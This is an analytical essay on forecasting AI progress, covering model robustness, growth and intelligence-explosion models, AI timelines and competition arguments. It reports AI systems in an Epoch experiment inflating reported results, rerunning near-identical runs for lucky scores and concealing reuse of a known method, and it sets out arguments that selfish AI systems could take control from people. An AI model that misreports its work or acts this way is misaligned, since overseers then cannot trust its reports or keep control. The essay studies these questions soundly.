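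In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) examined three arguments for treating agreement between models about the future climate as a reason for belief. The first is that the set of models probably includes at least one that gets the answer right. The second is that the models are much less likely to agree on a false answer than on a true one. The third is that agreement makes a claim to have evidence more secure, so that the claim would still hold if one assumption turned out to be wrong. Parker called the findings "disappointing". For the climate models of the time, none of these arguments showed that agreement on an interesting hypothesis made it likely to be true, or even that confidence in it should rise significantly.

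The case for global warming also rests on measurements and basic physics, so this does not undermine it. According to Dethier, a philosopher who studies climate models, most writers on the subject now accept that agreement between models adds little support for claims about the future climate. Dethier attributes the problem to agreement rather than to the models, so other ways of using the models may be more informative. One may be to run the same model with and without a disputed mechanism, as in the ice-cliff experiment.

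### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, proposes a way to tell when agreement is a reason for belief, using an example from physics. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. The cause might have been something peculiar to that pollen, so Brown tried other plants. It might have been a force found only in living matter, so he tried powdered minerals. The grains still moved. The physicist Jean Perrin later cited such experiments as evidence that invisible movements within the fluid were pushing the grains.

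On Schupbach's account, each new experiment was valuable because it ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. Two experiments could share the same water, dish and lamp, as long as they differed in a way that tested the rival explanation. How much a new result helps depends on how plausible the rival explanation was beforehand and how well it fitted the earlier results. Schupbach argues that the same holds for models, where the rival explanation is usually that some false assumption produced the result.

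Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, doubts that the account applies to computer models. Perrin's hypothesis explained why the grains moved, but the fact that a treatment will end an epidemic does not alone explain why a computer model predicts that it will. The explanation must also include the claim that the model is adequate, and two models with incompatible assumptions may not both be adequate for the right reasons.

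Harris illustrates the difficulty with a detective questioning people about a murder. In Room A, exactly one person saw the crime, and the detective doesn't know who. If everyone independently names the same suspect, the detective should become more confident, since the real witness is among them. Schupbach's account can't explain why, because they can't all have seen the murder. In Room B, either everyone saw it or nobody did, and they have all agreed to give the same answer, so the detective learns nothing more by questioning the others after the first person has answered.

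Room A is a good illustration of the condition that at least one model is adequate, while Room B is closer to a set of forecasts that are all based on the same copied assumption.

McLoone, Orzack and Sober (2025) renewed the older objection that whether a result follows from a set of assumptions is a matter of logic, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from another derivation. Lehtinen (2026), in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, answers that modellers are not perfect reasoners. They often don't know which assumption produces a result until they replace one and find that the result survives. That should make them more confident that the assumptions they kept are responsible. Lehtinen claims only that robustness increases support for a result, not that it makes the result highly probable, and holds that empirical support still requires evidence for the assumptions the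 models share. This seems right, and it is a much weaker claim than forecasters often make when they report that several models agree.

### Five models that share an assumption

The philosopher William Wimsatt valued independent methods because they are less likely to all mislead than any one of them is. If each of n methods has a probability p of being misleading, and they fail independently, the probability that all of them mislead is pⁿ. With five methods and p = 0.24, that is about 0.0008, but this result depends heavily on the failures being independent.

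Suppose five economic models all forecast that average incomes will be higher in 2100 than today, and all assume that no great war disrupts the world economy. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the forecaster starts out 50% confident that incomes will be higher, and that every model forecasts higher incomes if that is true. If incomes will not be higher, there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption makes all five models wrong. In the other 80% of cases, each model independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. The probability that a given model wrongly forecasts higher incomes, if they will not be higher, is therefore 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24.

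Let q be the probability that every model predicts "higher" when the truth is "not higher". By Bayes' rule, the forecaster's new probability is 1/(1 + q).

| Models that answer "higher" | q | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Five sharing the assumption | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Five fully independent | 0.0008 | 0.999 |
| Five sharing it, plus one independent of them | 0.048 | 0.95 |

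The four extra models raise the forecaster's probability by only about three percentage points. Together, the five models provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent models, and a hundred more of the same kind could not raise the probability above 0.834. A sixth model that is just as fallible, but for unrelated reasons, raises it far more. This fits Schupbach's account, because the sixth model tests whether the shared assumption produced the result.

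### How climate researchers count models

Climate researchers face this problem because their models share components and computer code, sometimes across research centres. Pennell and Reichler estimated in 2011 that a collection of 24 climate models was equivalent to only about eight independent ones. A simple correction is to give each research centre equal weight, but this doesn't account for code that centres have borrowed from one another.

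A more elaborate method weights each model by both its past performance and its similarity to the rest:

wᵢ ∝ exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / [1 + Σⱼ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)]

Dᵢ is the distance between model i's output and observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between the outputs of models i and j. The sum is over all the other models. A model that fits the observations badly has a small numerator. If five models are identical and unlike all the others, each has a denominator of 5, so together they get the weight of one model.

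Researchers must choose the two σ's, which determine how quickly weight falls with distance. If σ_D is small, a few models get nearly all the weight, and if it is large, past performance has no effect. Two runs of the same model can also get substantially different weights if one happens, by chance, to have had a warmer few decades.

Shared ancestry is also an imperfect guide to shared behaviour. Two models from one American laboratory have the same ocean, sea-ice and land components, but their global temperatures respond differently. And models can resemble each other because they both resemble the real climate, so a rule that marks models down for every similarity would penalise some of them for being accurate.

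A weighting scheme of this kind cannot correct an error that every model shares, because it only shifts weight among those models. The same is true when forecasters average probabilities across models of AI risk.

### Small errors and long forecasts

Even a nearly perfect model may be useless for some long forecasts. Frigg, Bradley, Du and Smith (2014) argued that in a nonlinear system, where effects are not proportional to causes, the slightest error in a model's structure can make its probabilities unreliable. Others call this the hawkmoth effect, after the butterfly effect, in which a tiny error in the starting point grows until it ruins the forecast.

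They used an imaginary fish pond. In a version of their example, x is the population as a share of the most the pond can hold, and the population at the next step is:

Model: 4x(1 − x)

Reality: 4x(1 − x) × [0.98 + 0.08x(1 − x)]

The two equations never differ by more than 0.005 after one step from the same population. If both start at 0.3, they are still fairly close after seven steps, at 0.87 and 0.90, but after ten steps the model gives 0.04 while the real population is 0.35.

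Forecasters can usually deal with an uncertain starting point by running the model from many nearby points and reporting the spread, but that doesn't help here. A forecaster who knows the starting population to within 0.0001 would forecast a population between 0.42 and 0.48 after eight steps. The real population would be between 0.32 and 0.37, a range to which the forecast gives zero probability.

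Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2019) replied that such examples do not show how common the problem is. The butterfly effect is a claim about nearly all nearby starting points, but a pair of equations whose predictions drift apart shows only that some small change in structure has a large effect. To show that most small changes do, someone would have to say what makes two equations "close" and which changes are physically reasonable. Theorems about structural stability do not show this either, because they concern whether any small change can alter the overall pattern of a system's behaviour, not how quickly a typical error ruins a forecast.

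The two sides are partly arguing about different quantities. Frigg and Smith, writing with David Stainforth, criticised official British projections that gave probabilities for local climate decades ahead, on squares 25 kilometres wide. They did not deny that the world is warming. The reply is most convincing for broad averages. In the pond, the long-run average population is 50% of capacity under the model and just under 50% in reality, even though the model forecasts step eight very badly. But if the model had left out a disease that kills half the fish, the average would be wrong too.

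The question of control in 2100 could resemble either case. If the answer depends on one early event, such as a treaty that narrowly fails, it is like the population at step eight. If competition keeps pushing societies towards the same result whatever happens along the way, it may be more like the average, and a rough model could get it right.

### A test for claims of robustness

Readers of a forecast described as robust can ask which models the forecaster compared, what they share, and which serious alternative the forecaster left out. An alternative is serious if well-informed people give it real weight and including it could change the answer. A forecaster who can't include it can at least state the result as a conditional, as Weisberg does for the pesticide.

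Economists and a statistical model both forecast growth of about 2% a year, but their agreement does only moderately well on this test. Both forecasts draw on a period when people did all the research, and the comparison included no model in which machines take over that work.

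## Why formal models of AI progress and growth give opposite answers

Economists have written some causal models of AI as equations, so forecasters can change one assumption at a time and see how the forecast changes. The assumption that matters most for long-run growth is how well plentiful machine work can make up for a shortage of human work.

Suppose production consists of many tasks. Machines do a share a of them, people do the rest, and each task starts with an input of 1. A standard way to combine the tasks is:

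Y = [a·M^ρ + (1 − a)·H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, M is the input to each automated task, H is the input to each human task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If machine work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, buyers raise the ratio of machine work to human work by σ%. Tasks are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Economists call this the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form because σ stays the same however much of each input the economy uses. At σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = M^a·H^(1 − a).

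Now let machines do 95% of tasks, and hold the input to the human tasks fixed. Output starts at 1 and changes as follows:

| σ | M rises by 10% | M rises 1,000-fold | M rises 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy substitutes) | 1.095 | 906 | 903,000 |
| 1 | 1.095 | 708 | 501,000 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.095 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| 1/3 (strong complements) | 1.094 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Output grows almost as much as the machines' input when tasks are easy substitutes. When they are strong complements, the remaining 5% of tasks limit total output, which never rises more than 4.5-fold. For example, a hospital that could read a thousand times as many scans would not treat many more patients with the same number of nurses.

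The same assumption determines long-run growth. If the input to automated tasks grows by 30% a year and the input to human tasks by 1%, output eventually grows at close to 30% a year when σ is above 1, but close to 1% when σ is below 1.

The column for a 10% rise is nearly the same in every row. All four values of σ would therefore fit output data from a period of modest automation about equally well, even though their forecasts for a thousandfold increase differ by a factor of 200. Although σ is formally a parameter, moving it past 1 creates or removes a ceiling on output, a change that usually comes from replacing one causal model with another.

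### What the growth models include and leave out

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) uses a task model of this kind and treats AI as the latest form of automation. According to the summary of its results in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), AI that automates research can raise growth, or even send output towards infinity in finite time, but essential tasks that are hard to improve can keep growth low even when automation is nearly complete.

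Economists call this limit the Baumol effect, in which work that does not become more productive takes a growing share of spending. In the example with σ = 0.5, the share of spending on human tasks rises from 5% to 98% after the thousandfold increase. With σ = 2, it falls to 0.2%.

Automation can also continue for a long time without growth accelerating. With σ = 0.5 and no workers changing tasks, the ceiling on output is 1 divided by the share of tasks that people still do. If that share halves every 35 years, the ceiling rises by 2% a year, about the usual growth rate in rich countries. Aghion, Jones and Jones included bottlenecks and automated research, but not a forecast of how soon AI will be able to do each task, so their framework shows which futures are possible but not which is likely.

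Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) estimates that AI will raise productivity by a total of about 0.7% over ten years, much less than most AI forecasters expect. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI will profitably affect in that time, just under 5%, by an average cost saving of about 14%. This calculation doesn't require a value for σ because, when a change is small, the gain is roughly the share of the economy affected times the size of the improvement. The 10% column hardly varies for the same reason.

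The estimate depends heavily on its two inputs, which came from studies of early language models. If AI instead affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, the same multiplication would give 25%, a change large enough that the approximation would start to fail. The estimate also leaves out AI speeding up scientific research.

Erdil and Besiroglu instead ask what happens once AI can do nearly all the work people do. They call growth explosive when world output in a year is more than 30% above its previous maximum, and describe three ways this could happen.

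One way AI could accelerate growth is through research. Today an economy can invest in more machines but not in more people. If AI can do human work, the economy can also invest in more workers, some of whom produce new ideas. Let d be the percentage by which output rises when all physical inputs rise by 1%, and r the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Growth then accelerates if d + r is greater than 1. Estimates for the US economy put r at about 0.32, so d only has to exceed 0.68. Doubling every factory, machine and worker should roughly double output, which would make d about 1, unless an input that can't be doubled, such as land, becomes scarce.

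Explosive growth could also come from copying AI workers, even without new ideas. Using 2023 computing prices and a mid-range estimate of how much computation a human brain does, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000. An economy that invested at least 20% of its output would then grow by more than 30% a year. If the brain does ten times as much computation, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices, though computing has been getting cheaper. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots and any rise in chip prices as demand grows.

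The third way is a one-off jump in output from automating many tasks quickly. Here Erdil and Besiroglu let workers move from automated tasks to the ones that machines cannot do. If f is the share of tasks still done by people and machine input is unlimited, output rises by a factor of:

f^(−1/(1 − σ))

With f = 5% and σ = 0.5, this is 400 if workers can change jobs and 20 if they can't, so that assumption changes the result twentyfold.

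Erdil and Besiroglu take 0.45 to 0.87 as a plausible range for σ, based on studies of how the US economy substitutes between capital and labour. If people still do 10% of tasks, the formula gives a 66-fold increase in output at the bottom of that range and a 49-million-fold increase at the top. They acknowledge that assuming unlimited machine input inflates the result when σ is close to 1. Past substitution between capital and labour may also be a poor guide to substitution between tasks AI can do and tasks it can't.

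The growth rate also depends on how long the gain takes. A hundredfold gain means growth of 58% a year over ten years, but only 6% a year over eighty.

Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine objections. They judge five of them, including regulation, shortages of land or energy, slow automation and difficulty in making AI systems reliably do what people want, to be each "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. They judge the other four, including a preference for goods and services that people produce and the fact that earlier technologies did not accelerate growth, to be each "very unlikely" to prevent it. Overall, they consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly everything.

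This conclusion depends on how correlated the objections are. Suppose five objections each have a 15% chance of blocking explosive growth and four each have a 5% chance. If they are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one blocks it. If the five likelier objections always hold together, and the other four hold only when those five do, the chance is 15%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are correlated, since very capable AI would help people get around several bottlenecks at once.

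Much of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and estimates of explosive growth arises because they assume different conditions. An economist could expect a gain of less than 1% from the AI of the next ten years and still think that growth would explode if AI could do all work.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Growth models of this kind often take the arrival of capable AI as given. Other models are built to explain its arrival, and include a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that improves AI.

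Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that a doubling of A halves the computing power needed for a given result. New progress depends on how far the field has already come and on research effort, R:

progress = θ·A^φ·R^λ

The number θ sets the overall pace. If φ is below 1, each percentage improvement takes more effort than the last, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because they duplicate some of each other's work.

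Now suppose that AI does the research and the number of chips is fixed. Twice the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Dividing progress by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ′·A^(φ + λ − 1)

The constant θ′ also absorbs the number of chips. If φ + λ is greater than 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If it is less than 1, progress continues but its growth rate falls.

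Two invented cases show how similar these outcomes can look at first. In both, φ is 0.5 and efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year, but λ is 0.4 in one and 0.6 in the other. After one year, efficiency has risen 2.8-fold in the slower case and 3.2-fold in the faster one, so a forecaster with imprecise data could hardly tell which case applied. After three years, the increases are 17-fold and 55-fold. After about nine years, efficiency has risen a thousandfold in the slower case, while the equation for the faster case gives infinite efficiency, though something physical would stop the growth before then.

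The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why this does not follow: ideas may get harder to find too quickly, or some other input may run short. They estimate the strength of the feedback by multiplying three quantities:

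- the return to research, meaning the percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more research effort
- the increase in research effort from better AI
- the increase in AI capability from greater efficiency

Progress accelerates without any additional people or chips if the product is greater than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI. They put the return to research at 1 and the effect of efficiency on capability at 6.5, so progress is self-sustaining if each additional point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, over a period in which its models gained 16 points. That is roughly 9% a point, and multiplying the three numbers gives about 0.56, below the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that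 progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, but that the feedback is getting stronger. They also think the engineers' figure is probably too high.

Changing one disputed input can reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues get a return to research of 1 by assuming that software efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. They also list an estimate that efficiency rose tenfold each year. Using that estimate, with everything else unchanged, raises the return to ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, and lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, which the 9% exceeds.

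Tadepalli (2026) uses a different model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and also finds that the rate of efficiency progress matters most. Most models of AI research imply that enough weak researchers are as good as one excellent researcher. Tadepalli considers this implausible. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

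Tadepalli therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, which is its capability, from the amount of research each chip does on those tasks, which is its efficiency. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans hold research back. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks. An explosion needs both of these conditions:

efficiency: λη/(1 − φ) > 1

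capability: λμ/[(1 − σ)(1 − φ)] > 1

When the technology improves by 1%, each chip does η% more research and the share of tasks left to humans shrinks by μ%. Tadepalli sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, at 0.61.

The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that drew each input from its range. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether one occurs, while learning all the other inputs would remove 24%. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth.

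These shares reflect only uncertainty about the parameters of one model. Every simulation assumes the same structure, so the shares are not a complete estimate of the probability of an explosion.

An acceleration could also be temporary or narrow. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part initially accounts for half the cost, eliminating the cost of one only doubles overall efficiency. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without becoming much better at most paid work. AI research would then accelerate while economic growth hardly changed. On the other hand, revenue from better AI can pay for more chips, which might add a feedback that the software-only models leave out.

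### Whether experiments run short of computing power

AI researchers usually have to test an idea by training a model, which takes chips as well as thought. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put research labour and computing power for experiments into a CES function and ask when AI that can replace human researchers would cause an explosion, with the number of chips fixed. The condition depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power:

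| σ | Condition for an explosion | Left-hand side if φ = 0.5, λ = 0.6, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.8 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5 |

γ is the weight on computing power. The last column uses the values from the faster invented case above, with γ added. That case explodes only if more thinking can easily replace experiments, for instance by choosing better ones or learning more from small ones. If σ is below 1, even unlimited AI researchers would still have to wait for chips. An explosion would then require φ above 1, in which case progress would accelerate even with a fixed human staff and no help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 fairly implausible.

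To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave 27 observations of one company in one year. They looked at how the amount of research computing per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. They did this with two specifications:

| Specification | What labour combines with | Estimate of σ (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
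| Baseline | Total research computing power | 2.58 (0.34) |
| Frontier experiments | Number of experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 (0.18) |

The specifications give opposite answers because a unit of computation became much cheaper while the largest models became much bigger. In the baseline specification, companies responded to cheaper computing by using far more of it per employee, which suggests that computing and labour are substitutes. But an experiment near the size of the largest models became more expensive, even relative to wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. This suggests that they could not do without such experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make experiments and labour perfect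 complements.

Both estimates have problems. If the baseline were right, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the result, but it did. The baseline estimate also fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold in their theory.

The frontier specification relies on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always one third of what the company used for training. This assumption makes the number of possible frontier experiments constant. An incorrect ratio would not matter if the true ratio had also stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research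 and development computing power for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs.

The data therefore do not show whether σ is above or below 1, and the plausibility of a software-only explosion depends on which it is. Tadepalli's model leaves out this bottleneck, so its 49% applies only if experiments do not run short of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomly vary how much labour and computing power teams get, then compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

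### The AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The model forecasts when AI will reach several milestones, starting with the "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group now expected AI to help less before that point.

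The model's inputs include future computing power, the number of human researchers, how well tasks substitute for one another, and "research taste" (skill in choosing what to investigate). The original version used time horizons to estimate how capable an automated coder has to be. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. On one set of software and research tasks, the time horizon of leading systems has doubled every four to seven months.

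The answer depends on whether later doublings of an AI system's time horizon take as long as earlier ones. Suppose a system has a time horizon of 10 hours, the next doubling takes five months, and an automated coder needs a horizon of 20,000 hours, or about ten working years. If each of the eleven doublings required takes five months, the horizon reaches 20,000 hours in 55 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, a pattern forecasters call superexponential, it gets there in 34 months and becomes infinite after 50. If each takes 10% longer than the one before, it gets there in 93 months.

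The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and the one that determines whether growth in the time horizon is superexponential can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate this parameter well, because the time horizon is too poorly defined. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published his criticism in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

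Measuring the horizon has also become harder as AI has improved. METR's (2026) estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the data. According to R&D World, leaving out some of the data gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of its figures a robust measurement. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* nevertheless argues that progress in time horizons is already well into the superexponential range. This may be another case of narrow progress, because the tasks it describes are software projects where the AI can repeatedly test and correct its own work.

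The AI Futures forecasters accepted much of the criticism. In 2026 they added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, using the revenue of AI companies and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. They now give uplift the most weight. A simplified version of this method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. One forecaster's central estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. With a doubling time of ten months, it would take 42 months.

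All three methods gave this forecaster nearly the same date, which the forecaster took as a reason for a little more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because the same person chose the parameters for each method and all three rely on the same projections of computing power and software progress. The group acknowledged that it might have unconsciously picked values that fitted its existing views.

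The distributions are wide, and the forecasters use their judgement to widen them further. With one member's inputs, the updated model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. That member thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. All these forecasts are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The updated model also includes the time needed to train a new AI system after each software improvement, which makes very fast progress beyond the automated coder less likely.

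Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. It assumes that AI never automates all of AI research and that people must do the rest. However fast AI does its share f of the tasks, human researchers work at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast as before. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. The date depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how quickly better AI turns into more automation. Kwa argues that any reasonable model will predict that AI surpasses human researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

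Kwa's simpler model agrees with the AI Futures Model, which shows that the larger model's forecast of very extensive automation in the 2030s does not depend on most of its detail. But Kwa built the simpler model from the larger one, and both assume that computing power will keep growing quickly. Kwa also could not test the simpler model on earlier years, because AI did little AI research before 2025.

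The two models still differ on full automation. In the AI Futures Model, AI eventually does all coding tasks, while in Kwa's it only approaches 100% of AI research. Both give similar dates for 99% automation, but only the AI Futures Model gives a date for 100%. Tadepalli also assumes that AI never does every research task, yet finds that an explosion is possible without full automation.

### A test of whether AI can do the research

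*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that tested whether AI can make a discovery in AI research from start to finish. Epoch chose a recent human-invented training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It gave two AI systems that had never seen the method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on a specialised chip, without internet access. Epoch asked them to invent a method that improved on a strong existing one, and compared their gains with those of the human method.

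GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and correcting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both systems repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and their reports made the results look better than they were.

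Newer systems did better but did not fully solve the task, even though the human method was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra, the highest scorer, rebuilt part of that method without disclosing it. This suggests that AI had difficulty both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one.

The finding most relevant to the feedback models may be that a person had to check every result. If checking and other human work made up 20% of research, Kwa's formula would limit the speed-up to fivefold, however fast AI did the rest. The test is good evidence that AI systems of mid-2026 could not do this kind of research unaided. It is much weaker evidence of how fast the share of automated work will grow, because it covers one discovery and Epoch has only begun to repeat it.

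AI can also speed up research without making discoveries alone, so the feedback can get stronger while people still choose the big ideas and check the work. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol at every stage of development, from debugging to running experiments. Anthropic says that people make less than 10% of the decisions about direction in its incremental research, though it adds that AI cannot yet design its own successor on its own. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Both companies have an interest in reporting impressive figures, but these figures are compatible with Epoch's result.

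### How far each answer moves

None of these models gives a growth rate for 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether growth will be explosive in any year this century, but explosive growth in the 2050s could end by 2100, leaving a very rich world that grows slowly. The growth figures in the table so come from the example at the start of the section, where automated input grows by 30% a year and human input by 1%. Forecasts based on past growth alone are about 2%.

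| Question | Low or slow answer | High or fast answer | How far the answer moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI capability rise or fall? | It rises, but its growth slows | It rises faster and faster | The direction stays the same while research continues |
| When will automation be complete? | Never, although AI does 99% of AI research by about 2032 (METR) | 2028 for coding, or 2049 with a different time-horizon trend (AI Futures Project) | By 21 years within one model, and from a date to "never" between models |
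| How fast will the economy grow in 2100? | About 1% a year if human and automated tasks are complements | About 30% a year if they are substitutes | About thirtyfold |
| Will AI progress accelerate rapidly without more chips or people? | No, if experiments and labour are complements (Whitfill and Wu) | Yes, if they are substitutes and φ + λ is above 1 | From no to yes, and it happens in 49% of simulations within one model (Tadepalli) |

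## Arguments about whether humans, AIs or competition will shape the far future

Growth models can forecast how much machines will produce, but they have no variable for who decides what the machines produce, so forecasts about control rest mostly on verbal arguments. Writing such an argument as premises and a conclusion helps locate disagreements, because anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject either a premise or the inference.

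### Why competition might shape the future

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, considered what could happen once minds can run on computers. The argument is roughly:

1. Minds will be able to copy and redesign themselves quickly.
2. Minds that give up everything that doesn't help them compete will grow faster than minds that don't.
3. No single power will be able to change what competition rewards.

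Conclusion: much of what people value in life will dwindle or vanish, even if nobody wants that.

Bostrom imagines people who have copied their minds onto computers and begin hiring modules to do their arithmetic, handle language and eventually make their personal decisions. Anyone who prefers to do their own thinking falls behind. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody conscious in it. In a second scenario, the workers are still conscious but do nothing except dull work.

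Even a small advantage in growth is enough if it lasts. Suppose people who make time for music and friendship own 99% of the world's resources, which grow by 4% a year, while single-minded competitors own 1%, which grows by 5%. The competitors would own half after about 480 years, but in 2100 they would still own only about 2%. If minds could copy themselves so fast that the competitors gained as much ground in a week as they do in a year in this example, they would own half in about nine years. The first premise therefore largely determines whether this argument matters for 2100 or only for much later.

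Bostrom argues that only a "singleton" could prevent such an outcome. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or a superintelligent machine. A country that subsidised music and friendship would fall behind countries that didn't. Bostrom claims only that we have no strong reason to assume the bad outcome isn't the default.

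The best reply is to the second premise. Minds with unusual values could compete as hard as anyone until they are safe from rivals, and then act on those values. A music lover who saves every penny for a distant concert builds wealth as fast as someone who only wants to be rich. Competition would then select for patience, but not for particular ultimate goals. This works only if such minds eventually become safe from rivals and still hold their original values when they do.

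A related argument applies natural selection to AI systems themselves:

1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy what worked.
3. Some systems spread faster than others.
4. The systems that spread fastest will tend to put their own spread ahead of human interests.

Conclusion: the most influential AI systems will act selfishly, and people will lose control to them.

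The first three premises are the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They are easy to accept but establish little, since web browsers also meet them and Chrome displaced Internet Explorer without harming humanity. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the fourth premise. One reason to accept it is that a company whose AI never breaks the law may lose business to one whose AI breaks it without getting caught. However, customers also choose AI systems that are useful to them, which favours systems that serve people. Customers may also choose systems that only seem useful, so the direction of selection depends on whether buyers and regulators can tell the difference, which becomes harder as AI systems come to know more than the people judging them.

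### Three ways to prevent an evolutionary future

Assadi identifies three conditions, any one of which could in principle stop competition from producing a future that almost no one would have chosen.

The first is a world government, which could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. It might form by agreement or by conquest. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% during the industrial revolution, and a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15% today to 95%.

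The second condition is strong coordination without a world government. For example, in the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by dividing their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved to the next one each day and policed the system themselves.

The third is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a community ignore its competitors. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, the hunter-gatherers there did not have to compete with farmers. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe may similarly isolate groups of galaxies from one another.

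Assadi then gives a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. With W for world government, C for strong coordination and D for strong defensive advantage:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no W) × P(no C | no W) × P(no D | no W and no C)

The vertical bar means "given that". If the three conditions are independent and each has probability p, the right-hand side is (1 − p)³. If they always occur together or not at all, it is 1 − p. The middle column assumes a 50% chance of each case. The probabilities in this table are invented, because Assadi does not argue for particular ones.

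| Probability of each condition | None occurs, if independent | None occurs, if partly correlated | None occurs, if they stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| 30% | 34% | 52% | 70% |
| 50% | 13% | 31% | 50% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 10% | 20% |

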